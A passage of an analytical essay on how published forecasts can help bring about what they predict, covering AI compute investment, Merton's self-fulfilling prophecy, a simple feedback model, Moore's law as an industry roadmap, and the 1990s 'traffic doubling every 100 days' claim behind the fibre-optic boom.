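# How forecasts of AI computing growth helped raise the money they predicted

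## How a forecast of computing growth can help bring itself about

Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of calculation, and since about 2017 researchers, executives and investors have published forecasts of how fast that amount will grow. Most predicted rapid growth, and so far growth has been rapid. The forecasters may have understood the trend. The forecasts may also have contributed to the growth, because their readers included the investors who pay for computing power and the officials who license it, and some of those readers may have acted on what they read. Both explanations can be true at once, and it is hard to work out how much of the growth each accounts for.

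In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to deploying 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, with reported revenue of about $13 billion a year. (The industry sizes data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The commitment equals more than a century of revenue at that rate, so others had to put up most of the money, and they were unlikely to do so unless they expected demand for AI computing to keep growing fast. If the 30 gigawatts get built, the predictions of rapid growth will have been right, but the capacity might not have been built without them.

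Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, and also the chips that supply it. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A compute extrapolation is a forecast that extends the past growth of AI compute into the future. In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, or one OOM about every year and a half. Three more years of growth at the lower rate would multiply compute by 64.

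A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, its data and its training compute. OpenAI researchers published a well-known set in January 2020, after finding that language models got steadily better at guessing the next word as all three grew. As MacKenzie points out, these laws are empirical generalisations that may break down, and they come with diminishing returns, since each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took. A scaling law also describes only how well a bigger model would perform if somebody built it, so anyone who extrapolates compute is also assuming that somebody will pay for it.

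### The five links

A forecast of computing growth can help bring itself about in five steps, though the evidence for them is uneven. First, people believe the forecast. Those believers then provide capital or grant permits for land and power. Builders turn the capital into chips and electricity, and AI companies use the resulting compute to make more capable models. Finally, somebody cites the result in support of the next forecast.

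Belief is easy to document, at least among insiders. MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalling that years before the 2020 measurements, the founders held a "religious" level of belief that AI would go on improving with scale. By February 2025 Altman was publicly making a claim investors could act on, writing that one could "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

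*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026), adds up the capital expenditure (capex, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. Most of this comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The timing is weak evidence that forecasts raised the money, because the spending followed the arrival of paying customers as well as the forecasts. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) credits customers, and lists the evidence behind the company's investment decisions as user growth, enterprise commitments, utilisation, revenue and progress in the models. But it also says that companies must plan AI infrastructure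 years before they need it. Today's utilisation figures can't determine how much capacity to order for three years' time, so planners must at some point extrapolate. Belief in future growth therefore has some role even on OpenAI's account, though the essay gives no way to estimate how large.

Turning money into working machines takes time, and more money doesn't always help. According to the industry analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, in October 2026 because other companies delivered capacity late. The cut was small, but Microsoft had budgeted the money and still couldn't get the capacity in time.

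*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a formal model of how growth in compute leads to growth in capability. It measures capability by time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving one halves the other. The supporting data are OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its agents from 2018 to 2025, both of which form approximately straight lines on a logarithmic plot. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two straight lines fit a proportional relation whether or not one quantity drives the other. Scaling laws are better evidence of a link between compute and capability, since they come from comparing models of many sizes, but they describe prediction error rather than useful work.

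The last link is citation, in which new forecasts cite the spending that earlier forecasts helped bring about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that compute can technically keep growing exponentially until around 2030, and mentions in the same passage that Meta and OpenAI have announced plans to spend $65 billion and $500 billion to support that growth. Wachter and Wachter put much more weight on spending. They argue that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match their capex, so the capex must reflect what the firms expect. From the investment projected through 2027, they infer that the AI sector's productivity will rise by a factor of about 2.7, and for the years to 2030 they also use industry forecasts. The inference is reasonable if the firms based their expectations on private knowledge of their own models and customers, but if some of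 their optimism came from published forecasts, part of that 2.7 counts the same optimism twice.

This loop differs from an ordinary business reinvesting its earnings. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models bring in users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Friar's figures fit this description. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's compute rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to over $20 billion. That cycle doesn't include a forecast, and wouldn't need one if revenue paid for everything. Belief in a forecast matters because the company has promised to build more than its customers have paid for so far.

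### Forecasts, targets, pitches and leading indicators

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a target is a statement of what the speaker intends to do. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts is a target with commitments behind it, so if the company ends up with 20, it will have missed a goal rather than made a wrong prediction. The distinction is less clear when a whole industry adopts a forecast as its timetable, as chipmakers did with Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals.

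A sales pitch is an attempt to get somebody to pay, and it may contain an honest forecast. Friar wrote that with more compute OpenAI would have won customers and revenue faster. This may well be true, and it's also what a company in need of capital would like its backers to think. Whether a statement is a pitch depends on whom the speaker was asking and for what, not on whether the speaker was sincere.

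A leading indicator is an early sign of something already under way, so a forecaster who relies on one can be right without causing the outcome. By late October 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had spent over $515 billion since January and had told investors to expect $720–740 billion for the full year. Anyone who predicted $730 billion that week was repeating the companies' plans, and the companies had already spent about 70% of the money. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate of $1.09 trillion for five firms rests on similar information, such as the $196.6 billion of leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet begun by March 2026.

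Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs start from Wall Street's estimates of the chipmaker Nvidia's future data-centre sales and work out the buildings and power those chips would require. This gives annual AI capex of $765 billion in 2026, rising later to $1.6 trillion. The analysts say they aren't forecasting demand for AI, but the sales estimates they start from are guesses about what the hyperscalers will buy. A utility that built a power station because of the $1.6 trillion figure would be relying on those guesses, and would make the figure a little easier to reach.

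### The bank run and the fixed point

The sociologist Robert Merton named this idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and gave its standard example, a run on a fictitious bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to take their money out, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset but prompts new behaviour that makes it true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet can't have this effect, because the prediction doesn't alter the comet's orbit. Merton was most worried that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction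 fail.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) says a belief helped cause an outcome if the outcome would have been different had people believed something else. If the outcome would have been the same, the belief only reflected reality, as when a forecaster repeats companies' capex guidance. People confuse the two cases because they look alike from the inside. Biggs also requires that at least some participants mistake their belief for a mere observation. That is too strict for AI compute, where the people raising the money sometimes describe the feedback openly. Looser definitions fit better: a self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely by being published, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Neither definition requires the forecast to start out false or anyone to misunderstand its effect.

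Biggs also distinguishes bank runs from investment bubbles. In a bank run, the bank's failure confirms the belief that it would fail. In a bubble, early investors get their high returns out of later investors' money, so the belief in high returns holds up for a while and then collapses. The forecast that compute will grow resembles the belief in a bank run, since spending on compute is enough to make it true. The forecast that compute will pay for itself is more like the belief in a bubble, and the same spending can fulfil the first forecast without settling whether the second is true.

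The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that if publishing a forecast changes the outcome, the forecast can be right only by luck, and that economic forecasting was therefore hopeless. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, replied that such a forecast could in principle be right without luck. Grunberg and Modigliani worked with prices, while Simon worked with election forecasts, where voters may back the predicted winner or rally to the underdog.

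*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a graphical version of the argument for a self-confirming forecast. The graph is a square, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both scaled from 0 to 1. A curve shows the outcome each forecast would produce once people reacted to it. The curve stays inside the square and runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, at least once. A forecast at such a point is self-confirming, since it comes true after everyone has reacted to it. The argument assumes that the outcome has limits and that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

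Proving that a self-confirming forecast exists is not enough to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own self-confirming forecast. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a richer model of an economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) is more hopeful about finding predictions that match their outcomes on average, but shows that they can still be nearly useless as predictions.

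Palacio-Vera also divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. An investor who buys into AI because everybody else is buying is a tracker, while one who holds off for fear of a glut is a hermit. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even where no correct private prediction was available. The only real obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

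### The simplest model

One line of algebra is enough to see how this plays out:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{forecast}$$

In this example, the outcome is a year's spending on AI compute, in billions of dollars. The spending that would happen regardless of the forecast is *a* = 100. The feedback strength is *b* = 0.5, meaning that each extra $1 billion in the published forecast raises spending by $0.5 billion.

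| Published forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome | Spending due to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | −50 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 250 | 50 | 150 |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 200 |

Only a forecast of 200 comes true exactly. Setting the forecast equal to the outcome gives the general formula for a self-confirming forecast, *a*/(1 − *b*). A forecast of 100 would be correct in a world without forecasts, but it is too low once published because publishing it raises the outcome. A forecast of 300 leads to an outcome of 250, which is 50 less than predicted. The forecaster will probably still get some credit for predicting the boom, even though 150 of the 250 exists only because of the forecast.

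Subtract the outcome from the forecast and rearrange, and the rule behind the third column appears:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{outcome} = (1 - b) \times (\text{forecast} - \text{self-confirming forecast})$$

A forecast of 300 is 100 above the self-confirming forecast, but it misses the outcome by only 50, because feedback multiplies the excess by (1 − *b*). At *b* = 0.9, the same excess would produce a miss of 10. Stronger feedback therefore makes a bad forecast look more accurate. When hermits outnumber trackers, *b* is negative and the factor is greater than one, so the miss is larger than the original excess.

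Suppose each year's forecaster publishes the previous year's outcome as the new forecast. If *b* is below one, the original exaggeration fades. Starting from a forecast of 300, the outcomes are 250, 225, 212.5 and so on, falling towards 200. With *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 200 yields 400, a forecast of 400 yields 700, and spending climbs until it reaches a limit on money, chips or electricity. If that limit is 1,000, then 1,000 is the self-confirming forecast. The 1954 proofs assume a limit of this kind when they require the outcome to be bounded.

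The model is crude, since reactions are unlikely to follow a straight line and *b* surely depends on who makes the forecast. Also, *a* is the outcome after a published forecast of zero, which isn't the same as the outcome with no published forecast, because people would then make their own. A more serious problem is that nobody observes *a* or *b*. A forecast of 200 followed by an outcome of 200 fits *a* = 200 with no feedback, *a* = 100 with *b* = 0.5, and *a* = 20 with *b* = 0.9 equally well. The forecast is exactly right in all three cases, but the share of the spending it caused ranges from zero to nine-tenths.

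So a track record can't settle whether a forecast helped bring itself about, and the evidence has to come from the history of each case. That history has to show exactly what somebody claimed, and whether the claim was a forecast, a target or a pitch. It also has to include a document or payment that connects the claim to the people who acted on it. The remaining questions are what would have happened without the claim, given whatever else was pushing the same way, and which parts of the outcome belief could not supply. For AI compute, those parts include chips and electricity, which suppliers have to deliver, and eventually customers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that exponential growth in frontier compute can persist only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expenditure.

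## Moore's law as an industry timetable

Moore's law began as an argument about the cheapest way to make a chip. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the packaging cost over more of them, but beyond some number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated the number that made each component cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put it at about 50 and predicted that it would reach 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. The number had been roughly doubling every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the article started as an internal Fairchild paper in which Moore drew a line through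 only five data points.

Moore also had something to sell. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuits onto silicon, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that the first integrated circuits cost far more than the hand-wired circuits they replaced, and that NASA and the US military were almost the only customers. Moore told other potential customers that the cost per component would fall to a tenth of its current level by 1970. His forecast depended on manufacturers being able to produce such circuits "in moderate quantities". Engineers who believed him and designed the circuits into their products would have helped to meet that condition. So even the original forecast could help bring about what it predicted, although nobody has shown how many orders it produced.

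Moore had co-founded Intel by the time he published *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), which explains the 65,000-fold growth that annual doubling had produced since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer features had made them about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

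The 1965 forecast had done well, though not as well as this sum implies. Moore's data point for 1975 was a chip with an experimental kind of memory that held 16,384 bits. Mack puts it at about 32,000 components, half the predicted number. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, complains that Moore counted it as having 64,000, and that Intel withdrew the product within months. I still consider half a good result for a thousandfold extrapolation.

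From the 1970s, manufacturers of memory chips brought out a new generation about every three years with four times the capacity of the last, which amounts to doubling every 18 months. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, points out that this rate is midway between Moore's faster forecast of 1965 and his slower one of 1975. Engineers and journalists called it Moore's law, and companies later planned around it, although they had observed it in their own products and Moore had not predicted it.

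### From a curve to a due date

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern with light), new chemicals, sometimes larger silicon wafers, and factories that can use them all. Different companies make these things, and they start work years in advance. A supplier that finishes two years before the others has spent its money too early, so each company has to guess when the others will be ready.

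Flamm suggests that in the 1980s, the regular timing of new memory chips let companies predict when their competitors would launch. Companies planned for a new generation every three years because they expected their competitors to do the same. Some might have preferred a different pace, but none wanted to launch a year after the competition. The forecast was self-fulfilling, and nobody needed to publish it because anyone in the business could infer the schedule from past launches.

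In the 1990s the American chip industry set dates for future advances in published roadmaps. These came out of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers that the Defense Department initially half-funded because it worried about Japanese competition. The first national roadmap appeared in 1992. *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (Miller and O'Leary, 2002) describes how the 13 member companies, which made over 80% of US output, prepared the 1994 edition with their suppliers. They first extrapolated the requirements for future chips. Every three years the smallest feature on a chip was to shrink to about 0.7 of its previous size, and a memory chip was to hold four times as many bits. Working groups then compared these requirements with the state of research and tried to agree on which approaches deserved money. Finally, each company decided whether to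 fit its own spending to the roadmap. The roadmap didn't oblige anyone to buy anything, but a maker of lithography machines could see from it when most of the American industry expected to need a given precision, which was valuable to a small supplier deciding whether to fund years of development.

Miller and O'Leary also spent four years studying how Intel approved its own investments, with access to internal documents and senior executives. A proposal had to promise a positive return, as at most companies, but it also had to fit the technology roadmap, which tied investment approvals directly to Moore's law. Intel's chief executive told them in 1998 that the company's core decisions rested on "a fundamental belief that Moore's Law will continue to be valid".

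Their worked example shows why Intel was so strict. If the 0.25-micron manufacturing process (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) had arrived three months later than the Pentium II processor designed for it, Intel would have had to make the chip on the older process, getting 58 good chips from each wafer instead of 120. Each finished processor would have cost $94 instead of $70. Over 20 million processors, the delay would have cost $480 million, nearly 6% of the year's operating income. Even an Intel manager who privately doubted the long-run trend would have had good reason to meet the next date.

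The dates themselves were open to negotiation. In 1994 Intel calculated that it would earn more from a new generation every two years than every three, even though its factories and products would become obsolete sooner. It then negotiated with the other consortium members and the suppliers, who agreed to a temporary two-year cycle, and the 1997 roadmap included the change. Setting the 1994 dates beside the introductions that Flamm reports gives a sense of the result:

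| Smallest feature (microns) | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 |

The 1994 roadmap was mostly an extrapolation, and the industry beat it by three years. The 1997 roadmap was closer to a target, since its writers had just decided to go faster. Flamm doubts that the roadmap alone caused the acceleration, because Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were putting pressure on American ones at the same time. He adds that it may be impossible to separate the practical benefits of coordination from the effect of the announcement, which gave suppliers a credible reason to expect the cycle to speed up soon.

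After 1997 the roadmap became international, with industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joining the American one. The 1999 edition scheduled a return to three-year cycles, but chipmakers introduced the 0.13-micron generation two years after the previous one. The forecast of slower progress doesn't seem to have slowed them down. The likely reason is that the roadmap set a minimum pace, since a company would lose sales by falling behind the published dates and gain sales by getting ahead of them. Optimistic forecasts may therefore have moved the industry more than pessimistic ones did, a difference that is missing from a model that assigns both the same feedback strength.

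### Did the forecast drive the industry?

Mack calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, kept going by companies that saw its benefits and feared falling behind. The historian Cyrus Mody explains the mechanism more fully in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). Chipmakers had cut back their own long-range research and left more of it to suppliers, universities and governments. These organisations depended on one another but could not see one another's plans, so they needed a common target. Mody argues that even chief executives felt they had no choice but to follow it, because they believed their collaborators and competitors had no choice either.

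The idea that belief in Moore's published numbers set the industry's pace fits the 1990s very well, and the Intel evidence supports it directly. It fits the early years much less well. Moore later said that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Flamm's figures show memory chip prices falling by about 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, just after Moore had predicted a slowdown, and by about 20% a year between 1985 and 1994, when the law was far better known. Competition and trade disputes also affect prices, so these figures aren't conclusive, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that belief in the law set the pace from the start.

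In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore deliberately designed the law as a tool for pushing innovation, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips and beating other companies. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other firms developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps. The forecast was still self-fulfilling, but on this account it came from a supplier's largest customer, which had money at stake in whether the supplier believed it.

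The sales argument of the 1965 article and Intel's lobbying for a two-year cycle are good evidence that Moore's law served as an industry timetable. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named the law, toured companies, universities and the military to persuade people that transistors could keep shrinking, and collected an updated plot from Moore before each trip. But Moore did not always sound as if he were setting out a plan. In 1975 he also extrapolated the size of silicon wafers to nearly two metres across by the year 2000, "just to demonstrate how ridiculous it is to extrapolate exponentials". I think the law gradually became a management tool as Intel grew more dependent on its suppliers.

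Tuomi denies that there was a law to fulfil. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, then about every 33 months after the 80386 processor came out, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Starting from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, the popular 18-month version of the law implies about 1.5 billion by 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Tuomi thinks the law survived because people kept changing what it measured and choosing data that suited it. But his own figures fit Moore's 1975 forecast of doubling every two years much better. From the same starting point, that rate gives about 52 million transistors in 2000, only about a quarter too high after 29 years.

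Tuomi also argues that the unusual economic conditions in which the industry grew, not Moore's law, drove it. In one of his examples, from the mid-1980s, Intel had a leading one-megabit memory chip but needed about $400 million of new factories to sell it in volume. Nobody in the memory business was making money, so Intel decided not to build them and left the market. Confidence in the technical trend wasn't enough to make Intel invest. Memory chips kept improving because other companies, many of them Japanese, continued to invest.

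This usefully corrects the idea that companies simply followed Moore's law, but the evidence from Intel's budgeting a decade later still stands. A timetable can steer spending even if it doesn't accurately describe forty years of history. It only has to be credible about the next two or three generations, and the people who wrote the roadmap could revise it when it was no longer credible.

### Curves older than the forecast

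The writer Kevin Kelly makes the best case against self-fulfilment in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009). He points to exponential trends that people can't have been working to maintain, because they didn't know about them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, going back to 1900, and found exponential growth through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. For most of that period, Moore's law had not yet been proposed. Kelly adds that the storage density of magnetic disks had been growing exponentially since 1956, and that the cost of reading DNA was falling exponentially while reviewers of a paper on the subject said they knew of no evidence for it.

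This older trend shows that computing can improve exponentially without a famous forecast, so Moore's law does not deserve credit for all the progress since 1965. It is much weaker evidence about how far the forecast changed the pace. In the simple model, the older trend is evidence that *a*, the part of the outcome that would have happened anyway, is large. The feedback strength *b* could still be well above zero, and the two-year cycle of the late 1990s is a reason to think it was.

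Kelly's own examples also show people choosing the pace. IBM owned the important disk patents, and for decades it held improvement in density to about 25% a year, which protected its profit margins. When smaller competitors began to improve faster, IBM ordered improvement of 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%. Kelly accepts that money and regulation can change the rate of improvement, and claims only that the direction comes from the technology. This narrower claim is a much weaker challenge to the self-fulfilling account, which is mostly about the rate.

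Kelly's sample is also selective, because he went looking for technologies with exponential progress, and he acknowledges that most don't have it. He asked why solar panels and batteries showed no such curve if belief was all it took. That example no longer supports his argument, since the prices of both fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s.

His argument is more convincing when he imagines trying to stop Moore's law by announcing its end. A single company that carried on regardless would force the others to follow. Something similar happened when IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that the law had ten years left, then predicted the same again in 1988. Neither prediction visibly affected investment. If belief alone had been sustaining the trend, doubts from such a prominent source should have weakened it.

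### What belief could not supply

The trend slowed mainly for physical and economic reasons. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. Mack dates its breakdown to the early 2000s, when transistor dimensions fell below 100 nanometres. Current began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, and engineers could no longer cut the voltage as they had before. Shrinking a transistor still made it cheaper, but no longer improved both its speed and its power use.

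Then the cost advantage began to shrink too. Chipmakers had long kept the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant, so halving a transistor's area halved its cost. In the decade before 2015, according to Mack, the cost per area rose by about 10% a year while the area per transistor fell by about 25%. Each transistor therefore became about 17% cheaper every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825) instead of 25%. *Measuring Moore's Law*, a later study by Flamm, finds evidence that price declines slowed for memory chips, Intel's processors and chips from contract manufacturers.

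Lithography was a large part of the problem. The industry planned to move to machines that used extreme ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. SEMATECH's members had encouraged suppliers to work on the technology in the 1990s. The industry originally expected it by 2004, but chipmakers didn't use it for mass production until about 2019. In the meantime they printed the finest patterns in two passes, which took twice as long. The roadmap gave suppliers a reason to keep working on a very difficult machine, but it didn't keep them on schedule. The international roadmap ended in 2016.

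Belief in Moore's law could bring forward an investment or get several companies to finish their work in the same year, but it couldn't stop electrons from leaking or make a new generation of chips worth building once the savings no longer covered the cost. Forecasts of AI compute are easier to fulfil in one respect, because most of them concern total compute, which a company can increase by buying more of the same chips if investors will pay for them and suppliers can deliver. Moore's law concerned how much a manufacturer could fit on a chip at a given cost, which a customer can't improve just by placing a bigger order.

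## The internet traffic claim that fed the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent tens of billions of dollars burying fibre-optic cable. Many of their executives and backers believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. The companies could buy more network capacity, as companies can buy more AI chips today, but they had no direct way to buy people's use of the network.

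The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between local networks). *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002), a Wall Street Journal article, traced the first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in April 1998 in its report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues). One chapter credited the estimate to UUNET, but the introduction listed it as a fact, just after warning that reliable statistics were hard to find. The Associated Press then reported the figure with the attribution "the government said". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also repeated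 it, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies.

WorldCom later said the figure described the capacity of UUNET's network, not the traffic on it. Statements that the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko collected in a 2010 message to network engineers partly support this. In May 2000 O'Dell told a Stanford audience that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months, and at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. But others at UUNET were less careful about the distinction. In September 2000 its chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

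### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured the traffic

Until the end of 1994 the National Science Foundation funded the main US backbone, and its traffic statistics were public. Commercial carriers then took over and mostly kept their numbers to themselves. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), had to piece together the traffic at the end of 1997 from whatever was public. Both worked at AT&T's research laboratory. They made three estimates:

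| What they knew | What they assumed | Backbone traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million home accounts, each online 25 hours a month and receiving about 5,000 bits a second | Businesses produced at least as much traffic as homes | At least 2,000 |
| 1,200 terabytes a month passed through the public points where networks exchange traffic | These points handled about 30% of the total | 4,000 |
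| The carrier MCI reported about 740 terabytes a month | MCI had 20–30% of the total | 2,500–3,700 |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how rough the assumptions are. Coffman and Odlyzko based their growth rate on traffic at the public exchange points, which had doubled annually from late 1996 to April 1998. They acknowledged that this could understate growth if carriers were moving traffic to private connections. Figures for MCI's own traffic don't have that problem, and they also show growth of about 100% a year.

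Their figures also show why the claim was believable. Backbone traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 110 days, so UUNET's figure was nearly right for those two years. Web browsers had arrived, and millions of people were signing up for internet access at home. In 1997 traffic only doubled, to about 3,000 terabytes a month, but the Inktomi paper behind the Commerce Department's report used no data from after 1996.

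Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold in three years. A company that built for the claimed growth would have ended up with roughly 250 times the capacity it needed.

Even the correct growth rate for internet traffic would have misled anyone who applied it to the whole long-distance network. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* points out that the internet accounted for only about a tenth of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Most of the rest carried phone calls and private corporate data, which were growing much more slowly.

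### Why the money arrived

The claim was useful to anyone with fibre to sell. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth* (2000), James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, used it when he presented quarterly results to financial analysts in late 2000. He cited the doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that the supply of US fibre couldn't meet demand within the next few years. If that had been true, Level 3 could have expected high prices for its capacity.

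Analysts at investment banks passed similar expectations on to investors. Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, recommending Level 3 in April 1998, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. The banks also earned fees for helping these companies raise capital. Scott Cleland, who ran an independent research firm, told PBS in Smith (2003), *The Wall Street Fix*, that a fund manager with doubts about WorldCom could either sell and fall behind competitors while the shares kept rising, or hold on and lose together with everyone else. Even without believing the forecast, such a manager would be a tracker in Palacio-Vera's sense.

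Inside the companies, the claim helped people get their budgets approved. In 2010 Odlyzko asked engineers for their memories of the period and posted a summary of their replies. One recalled that before the mid-1990s surge, engineers at a large carrier routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts. By the peak of the boom, marketers were telling the engineers to plan for twice what the engineers thought necessary. AT&T's chief executive, Michael Armstrong, later told CNBC how the claim affected construction: "We were backfilling that expectation with laying cables" (quoted in theodp (2026), *Long Before Tech CEOs Turned To Layoffs To Cover AI Expenses*).

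This is good evidence that the claim influenced some construction, but companies could also raise money without it. In November 1998 Metromedia Fiber Network, which built city fibre networks, sold $650 million of notes paying 10% interest. Its prospectus, *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1999), gives several reasons to expect rising demand, including research showing data traffic growing by 35% a year. That figure covers more than internet traffic, but it is far below 1,000%. The company also expected business from the many new carriers that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had allowed into the market. IT World Canada likewise links the glut to both growing demand and new laws that let in many companies.

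So the 100-day figure probably enlarged a boom that was already under way and made it harder to question. Nobody has shown how much it added. WorldCom's accounting fraud, which eventually came to $11 billion, makes the effect even harder to measure, because competitors and investors were also reacting to profits that didn't exist.

### Why the money did not create the traffic

A company could finance fibre years before anybody used it, as long as lenders and shareholders expected customers to come. But traffic depended on people having computers, something worth downloading and a fast connection between the backbone and their homes or offices. In 2000 most users still had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes companies that had paid $1 million a mile or more to lay cable under city streets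 and then ran out of money to connect the buildings, some only yards away.

Even when new capacity reached users, it did not always make traffic grow much faster. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had a badly congested connection to the United States in 1998. Odlyzko reports that when SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of that year, traffic growth sped up only slightly and briefly. In 2000 SWITCH increased capacity almost fivefold in two steps, and traffic kept growing at its usual rate. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by 88%. Universities may not be typical users, but they had good local connections and plenty to download, so if extra capacity strongly increased traffic anywhere, it should have done so there.

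Capacity mattered where it was scarce. Some engineers who replied to Odlyzko said shortages of equipment and links had contributed to the 1997 slowdown. But once carriers fixed those shortages, additional fibre had little effect on what people did online.

In the simple model, the published claim had a substantial feedback strength on spending and almost none on traffic. UUNET confused capacity with traffic, which hid this difference. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who had become a WorldCom executive, defended the figure as an honest description of the demand UUNET was seeing from internet service providers. But a provider that expected traffic to explode would order capacity in advance. UUNET would then expand to meet the orders, and anyone who mistook the expansion for traffic growth would think the expectation had been confirmed. Odlyzko thinks something like this happened in 1997 and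 1998, when a surge in capacity followed the earlier surge in traffic and made the claim more credible.

### The glut and the losses

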